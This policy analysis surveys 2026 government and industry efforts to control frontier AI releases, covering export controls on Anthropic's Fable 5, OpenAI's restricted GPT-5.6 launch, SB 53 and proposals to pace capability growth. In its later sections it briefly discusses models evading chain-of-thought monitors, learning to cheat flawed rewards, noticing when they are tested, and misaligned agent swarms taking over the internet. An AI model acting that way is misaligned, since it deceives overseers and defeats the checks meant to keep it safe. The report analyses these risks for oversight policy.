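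Some observers suspected that the government had other motives. Harris and Cho recount in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that Trump had ordered federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's technology after a dispute over military use of Claude. The Council on Foreign Relations reports another theory, that Anthropic had given a South Korean telecoms company access to a powerful version of the model without White House permission. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to control other companies' models with similar hacking abilities. That is hard to explain if the danger was the only reason. But the government also limited OpenAI's next model two weeks later, which is evidence that it wasn't only trying to punish Anthropic.

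On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again, according to Fortune (2026). He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 went back on sale the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. DW reports that Lutnick's conditions included finding and addressing security risks proactively. Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models, along with staff and computing power to help test them.

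### How export law came to cover a chatbot

The government did not publish its legal basis for the June order, but Rozenshtein thinks it was most likely the Export Administration Regulations, which cover technology as well as goods. Under these rules, sharing controlled technology with a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which immediately requires it to get a licence, without the public consultation a new regulation would need. The department had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. According to Rozenshtein, the June order was the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

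Whether the rules really apply depends on what a foreign user receives:

- **The weights.** These are the clearest example of a technology, but they stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model. A control on weights alone would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might be needed to fix the safeguards.
- **The answers.** Instructions for a cyberattack could count as controlled technology. A ban on all foreign use then makes sense only if the safeguards can't stop the model from giving such answers.
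- **Use of the model.** Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software over the internet. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend them to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought the existing rules didn't go that far.

An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog also casts doubt on the second argument, because the department has said that potential access to technology does not count as releasing it, and a model's answer doesn't exist until someone asks for it. Listing model weights as a controlled item would have been simpler, but in May 2025 the Trump administration had rescinded the rule that would have listed them.

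### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June, after showing it to the government for about a month. At the government's request, it limited the initial release to about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had thought it might have to stagger the release but had not expected the government to approve customers individually. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a wide release.

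In its announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI gave two reasons for the limit. One was the government's request, which it said should not become the "long-term default". The other was its own caution. It wrote that tests could not capture every way people might use the model, and that this uncertainty was partly why it chose a phased release.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limit "bad news" and said the company had been planning an open launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. OpenAI might have released the model in stages anyway, but the request very probably explains why it started with so few customers.

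### Telling a choice from a request or an order

In each of these cases, customers found only that the model was unavailable or would not do something. The companies' statements and later conduct show who was responsible.

| Limit (2026) | Who decided | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5's block on hacking, from 9 June | Anthropic | It set the block before the government's letter and kept it after the controls ended |
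| Fable 5 off the market, 12 June to 1 July | The government, by order | Anthropic objected publicly and restored the model a day after the controls ended |
| Fable 5's extra classifier, from 1 July | Anthropic, under government pressure | It blocked behaviour that it considered routine defensive work |
| GPT-5.6 limited to about 20 companies, from 26 June | OpenAI, at the government's request | Altman said that OpenAI had planned an open launch |

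Anthropic's actions after the obstacle went away are the strongest evidence here. Altman's remark is also more believable than most company statements, because he could have let OpenAI take credit for being careful.

The line between a request and an order is less clear than the table suggests. OpenAI called its decision voluntary, according to Fortune (2026), but the government had just shut down a competitor's model. If Sacks is right, Anthropic also received a request first, and the government issued the order only because Anthropic refused. Agreeing to a request under those conditions shows very little about a company's concern for safety.

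Later cases may be harder to classify. The government has said it holds 28 records, dated 25 June to 17 September, in which it told AI companies which trusted partners it had cleared for early access. OpenAI first released GPT-6 Astra to a limited group of organisations on 3 September, within that period. Altman said officials had not asked for changes to Astra's safeguards, but that leaves open whether they helped decide who got it first. Companies also have a reason not to disclose government requests. A source told Axios that Trump's AI framework relies on companies wanting to stay in the government's "good graces" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).

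### What the government has kept secret

The White House finished the voluntary framework at the end of July but decided not to publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported some of the contents. During the 30-day review, a developer's model would stay in a high-security environment, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who used it. Officials from several agencies would take part. The framework also says it does not restrict open models once they are released.

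*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an October analysis for the legal site Lawfare, lists what was still unclear, including which models the framework covers, who has been allowed to read it and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The secrecy may also keep companies from taking part. According to Semafor, people in the industry worried that firms the White House had not briefed would not volunteer for a review they knew so little about.

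The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the records on 1 September. On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would release none of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the list:

- the framework itself, which is seven pages long
- a seven-page draft executive order from May, the only record the government cited on its legal authority
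- the 28 records about trusted partners, which take up the other 46 pages

The government said disclosure could gravely damage national security, and that the partner names came from companies' confidential customer lists. Those are plausible reasons to withhold names and details of tests. They are less convincing as reasons to withhold the legal authority for a review, since naming the law would not help anyone carry out a cyberattack.

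### What companies have to disclose

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, as Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) explains, so the main disclosure duties come from the states. The strictest rules in California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, apply to companies that have used more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million.

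How much such a company must disclose depends on who can use the model.

| Situation | What SB 53 requires | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Customers or partners can use the model | A report on the model, by the time of release | The public |
| Only the company uses it | A general account, in the company's safety framework, of how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use | The public |
| The company assesses catastrophic risk from internal use | A summary, every three months or on another reasonable schedule | California's Office of Emergency Services |
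| A critical safety incident occurs | A report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | State officials |

A restricted release counts as a release unless the outsiders who get the model have it mainly to develop or evaluate it. Anthropic therefore has to publish a report on Mythos 5, even though few organisations can use it, but not on a model like its internal Model 2. The public can't use California's open-records law to get the summaries about internal use.

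SB 53 does not require a company to announce that it has an unreleased model, say what the model can do or explain why it is holding the model back. The company's duties are the same whether it withholds the model for safety or to save money. The law is more useful once a company chooses to explain itself, because it bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

### Three proposals in Congress

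By early December, members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate the most advanced models. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and that none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Who may block a release | Models kept for internal use | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
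| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | The new regulator | No binding federal safety standards for any model | Evaluations under the new regulator |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | The new regulator, which must approve each advanced model before release | The approval rule applies only when a company wants to release a model | Evaluations under the new regulator |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | The new regulator | Government evaluators inside the company could see them, and limits on the growth of capabilities could affect them | Government evaluators working inside AI companies |

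The MONITOR Act differs most when the regulator is slow. If officials only have the power to block a model, the company can release it while they are still deciding, but if the company needs approval, it has to wait. The approval rule might have spared customers the disruption in June, because officials would have had to raise their objections before Fable 5 went on sale.

The SAFE AI Act would do the most to address the problem of unseen models. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against others, giving them a financial reason to contain models they use only in-house. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not apply until the middle of 2028.

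A regulator would also need enough experts. The Commerce Department already has a centre that tests AI models, but its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It has no permanent director, and Congress began asking in August why the centre had stopped publishing its safety reports. According to *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, an Associated Press article published by América TeVé, the centre's officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that this arrangement could let politicians change or suppress the centre's findings.

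### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a safety agreement. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four commitments. Each company will monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. It will also bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this.

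The signatories met officials on 3 December to set deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that they agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December. They also committed to having minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 and aim to have the board committees meet by then.

The accord covers training as well as release, so the auditors could examine models a company hasn't released. But its four commitments don't require a company to withhold a dangerous model or to tell the public when it withholds one. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it isn't legally enforceable. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. Two companies could therefore pass their audits while meeting very different standards.

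### Should the government control releases?

The main argument for public authority is accountability. When Anthropic chose the partners for Project Glasswing, organisations it turned down had no public body to appeal to. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, as long as it follows a fair and transparent process set out in law.

The second argument is that if every developer has to wait, none falls behind its rivals by being cautious. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause partly because its rivals might not have paused too. The America First Policy Institute supports the voluntary framework partly because it standardises the early access programmes that companies had been running on their own.

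The June order provided neither benefit, because it applied to one company and nobody outside the government knew what standard Fable 5 had failed. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result the worst version of a licensing system because it was arbitrary and came after the release. These objections are to how the government used its power, and a law with published criteria could address most of them.

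Political misuse is harder to prevent. Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress analysis, imagines an administration secretly giving its own party early access to a new model before an election and denying it to the other party. The Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* warns that officials could punish a company because they dislike its model's political answers. It also reports that Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's AI task force, said the government would probably use export controls again on a company that did not "cooperate". A company can't know in advance what cooperating would require.

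Government review can also delay people who would use a model for defence. Anthropic's first Glasswing partners had about 20 weeks with Mythos Preview before a freely available model from a Chinese company could build attacks nearly as well. If the US government had first spent 30 days reviewing Mythos Preview, the partners would have had about 16 weeks, because the review would not have delayed the Chinese company.

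Conner wants Congress to let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the restriction. Disclosure would probably help most in a case like Fable 5's. The controls lasted only 18 days, so a court might not have ruled before they ended, but a published explanation would have let outside experts test the government's claim within hours.

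## Proposals for shared limits on capability

A company that slows down for safety gives its rivals time to catch up or pull ahead. In late November 2026, leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic proposed ways for all leading developers to slow down together. OpenAI suggested that companies agree not to exceed a common score until they can monitor their models better. Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked Congress to require a waiting period before developers may use a new model to help build the next one.

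### Why slowing down alone is hard

Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei called Anthropic's six-week training delay "very substantial". He wrote that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Meanwhile, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. OpenAI said it also paused training and tests of its most capable models in September, at a "real competitive cost" and without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*.

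Suppose two companies, A and B, each choose whether to slow down or race. In each cell of the table, the number on the left is the value of the outcome to A and the number on the right is its value to B. (I have made up the numbers.)

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

When two AI companies compete, each does better by slowing down if the other does too, because both get safer models and neither falls behind, but each does better by racing if the other races. Two companies that both prefer the safe outcome can therefore still end up racing because neither trusts the other to slow down.

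A's choice depends on the probability $p$ that B will slow. On average, slowing is worth $3p$ to A and racing is worth $2p + (1-p) = 1 + p$, so A should slow only if $p$ is above one half. If A can't see what B is doing and thinks there is a 40% chance that B will slow, A races. If an outside evaluator could confirm that B had slowed, A would slow too, even though its payoffs are the same.

Verification alone doesn't work if a company gains most by racing while its rival waits. If the payoff for doing so rises from 2 to 4, each company does better by racing whatever the other does. A fine worth 2 points for racing makes slowing the better choice, as long as a company that races has more than a 50% chance of getting caught.

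A voluntary agreement like the one OpenAI proposes could therefore work if companies mainly fear being left behind, but if they mainly want to win, shared limits would require something closer to the law Amodei wants.

### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposes that developers agree on a first limit for their models and on what they must achieve before exceeding it. He would base the limit on "perplexity and other measurements". The condition might be developing a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he set no first limit or date.

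Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. At each point in a test text, the model gives every possible next token a probability. The tester records the probability $p_i$ that the model gave to the token that actually came next, then averages the negative logarithms over all $N$ tokens:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\right)$$

The average inside the brackets is the log-perplexity, also called the loss. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.693 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were guessing between two equally likely options. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

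OpenAI published the log-perplexity of its models on a fixed sample of its own code that it keeps out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The perplexities below are calculated assuming that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

| OpenAI's models | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Ability that appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
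| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | Productive step-by-step reasoning in writing |
| Recent models | Below 0.80 | Below 2.23 | Major advances in hacking and mathematics |
| The model behind its maths breakthroughs | 0.76 | 2.14 | Answers to long-standing open problems |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Unknown |

The improvement from 2.7 options per token to 2.1 multiplies with each token, so it becomes large over a long text. On these figures, the model at 0.76 gives a typical 100-token stretch of the test code about ten billion times the probability that GPT-3.5 gave it.

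Pachocki acknowledges that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score. He expects more surprises, including abilities that companies aren't testing for. That is a good argument for a general limit, since a company can't set a threshold for a dangerous skill it hasn't thought of. He also expects that AI could start making major discoveries about pretraining as soon as 2027, and doubts that monitoring would improve fast enough to keep up.

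However, the score is only loosely linked to what a model can do. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4 had almost three years earlier, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from later stages of training. He also questions whether the lower score caused the leap in mathematics, since much else about the models was improving at the same time.

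On 30 November Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, expanded on the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limiting how much smarter than people superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) may become. Companies would also have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. They argued that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if it were too far beyond their understanding. The limits could rise as safety measures improve and people become more capable.

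Perplexity compares models with one another, so it is a poor measure of how far AI has moved ahead of people. A score of 0.70 doesn't show how much smarter than a person a model is. *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary (Downes, 2026), called the statement a fancy way of saying there are no limits. Downes is right that it doesn't commit OpenAI to a number, but OpenAI did publish commercially sensitive figures that companies would need in order to agree on one.

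### Comparing scores between companies

Companies test their models on different texts and divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each have a total loss of 30 on the same passage. If one company's software divides the passage into 30 tokens and the other's divides it into 40, the first model has a log-perplexity of 1.0 and the second has 0.75. That difference is larger than OpenAI's improvement from GPT-3.5 to the model that scored 0.76, even though the two models predict the passage equally well.

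Microsoft got round this problem by testing its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's code sample, with OpenAI's permission and the same method of dividing text. The model scored 0.819, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. In a post that thezvi reprints, Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, said other companies might need to report the loss per byte of text, which doesn't depend on how they divide it. They would also need a different test set, because OpenAI doesn't normally share its own.

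A common limit could also make a stalled company look like a careful one. If a company's training methods couldn't reduce the loss below 0.70, it could claim to be respecting a limit of 0.70. An evaluator inside the company could check this claim, because developers can usually predict the loss of a large training run from smaller ones. A forecast of 0.66, together with enough chips for the run, would be good evidence that the company could have gone further.

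### Anthropic's reply

On 4 December, Anthropic published its own loss curve, which runs from Claude 1 to its latest internal models. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that only the curve's shape can be compared with OpenAI's, because each company measured loss on its own data and in its own units. Outsiders therefore can't tell which company a given limit would stop first.

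Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed OpenAI's openness and called loss an excellent research tool. He objected to using it as a limit, mainly because it misses what models learn later, in reinforcement learning (RL). To show how much it misses, he compared loss with scores on Anthropic's capability index. The Chinese technology site IT之家 gives the figures in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

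| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same as 3.6 and 3.7 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Nearly the same as 3.5 and 3.7 | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly the same as 3.5 and 3.6 | 140 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher on the index. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but the gap between their index scores equals about ten months of progress at the rate in Anthropic's August report, about 1.5 points a month.

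Kaplan also warned that companies could game the measure. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, changes to the training set-or test format can change the result. A company close to the limit would want its model to look less capable than it is. For example, it could leave most code out of pretraining and teach the model to program later, in a stage the measurement doesn't cover.

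He also worries that limiting pretraining would push companies to rely more on RL, which may be more dangerous because flawed rewards can teach a model to cheat. Anthropic's own tests give this some support, since the models with more pretraining seemed to behave better. On its automated measure of misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. But Kaplan cautioned that models have also become better at noticing when they are being tested, which could explain part of the improvement.

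Kaplan instead suggests combining capability benchmarks run after all training, direct tests of how well a model can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants outside auditors and a delay before a company uses a new model to develop its successor.

Pachocki had already conceded that perplexity misses advances outside pretraining and had proposed using it alongside other measurements, so the two scientists disagree less than some headlines suggested. Benchmarks are also imperfect because they stop being informative once models reach the top scores, as happened with some of Anthropic's tests by August. A rule that stopped a company when it reached either a loss limit or a benchmark limit would be harder to get around, because more RL would raise the benchmark score even if the loss stayed the same.

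Training compute is easier to count, and California's SB 53 already uses a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. But Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed on 4 December that most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less, including some that advanced the frontier. He attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. Anthropic wants to lower the threshold for large developers to 10<sup>25</sup>, which McCandlish thinks would affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals.

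### Amodei's plan for governments

Amodei set out his plan in two essays. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, written in September, Amodei (2026) said that slowing down had made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He now thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and the Hugging Face break-in had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet.

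Dario Amodei proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that their governments seek agreements with authoritarian states. He noted that some coordination between companies is legally difficult and would need government support. Competition law, for instance, generally stops rivals from agreeing to restrict what they sell. Sam Altman replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*.

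Amodei's November essay turned to legislation, because he thought only a law could ensure that most companies complied. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) explains several of his five principles:

- **Risk assessment.** Companies would assess risks before each new training run and before using a model in-house, as well as before release. They would report serious incidents publicly.
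- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed independent organisations would test models, and a regulator could ban the release of a dangerous one.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Outside experts would check from inside each company whether it was following its security rules.
- **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A newly trained frontier model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before it could help build a more capable one. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
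- **Pacing the frontier.** Capability thresholds would govern how fast the most advanced models improve.

Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The wait would stop AI from improving itself faster and faster, and give people time to study each model before it helped build the next. Even if a model could build its successor instantly, a company could produce only about six generations a year with a 60-day wait, or four with a 90-day wait.

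A 60-day rule would already slow Anthropic down more than its own 14-day wait does. If the company finished its internal Model 2 in mid-July, for example, the rule would have kept it from using that model to develop successors until mid-September, when Model 3 may already have been complete.

Lawmakers would have to define "new model" carefully. Otherwise a company could keep improving one model in small steps, and the rule's time period would never restart.

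Anthropic has not promised to follow this plan alone. In its prospectus, as quoted by thezvi, it tells investors that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". This is consistent with wanting to slow down only if other companies do.

### Objections and replies

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argued that regulating companies with large legal teams would let them write the rules and shut out newcomers. Freedom Bunker reports that he also considered the regulator the weak point of Amodei's plan, because Amodei wrote at length about aligning AI but did not discuss how to align the officials who could switch it off. The government's unexplained order against Fable 5 in June makes his concern about officials reasonable.

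Amodei partly answers the charge of protecting incumbents. In passages reprinted in thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he writes that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas, and that following the rules should not protect a company from lawsuits. Large companies would gain much from the opposite policies. But thezvi reported in October that a leaked draft bill from Anthropic would have overridden significant parts of state law, so critics have reason to judge the company by the bills it supports.

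Others think the plan is too weak. Thezvi points out that the main developers already test their models before release, so a duty to test changes little unless somebody can act on the results. The regulator Amodei proposes could ban a release, but thezvi asks who would decide whether a company's risk assessment was good enough. He thinks a company could easily write one that met the letter of the law. Anthropic has a compliance framework for California's law that is separate from its own safety policy.

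thezvi also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if everyone joined it. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. thezvi found no explanation of how the company would discover this in time.

A US law would not slow Chinese developers. If each 60-day wait delayed American companies by the full 60 days, three waits would use up a six-month lead. The real loss would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models in the meantime. According to thezvi's summary, Amodei replies that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. Amodei also favours keeping export controls while seeking cooperation with China on safety.

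The plan would also need political support for a compulsory rule, and President Trump has so far preferred voluntary ones, as in his June executive order and the September accord. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* describes the accord as emphasising self-regulation. Amodei replies that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

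Altman suggested that discussing perplexity, which would not require a new law, could further the accord's goals. The signatories are due to hire outside auditors by the end of December. If the companies allow it, these auditors could record each company's loss on a common test before anyone agrees on a limit.
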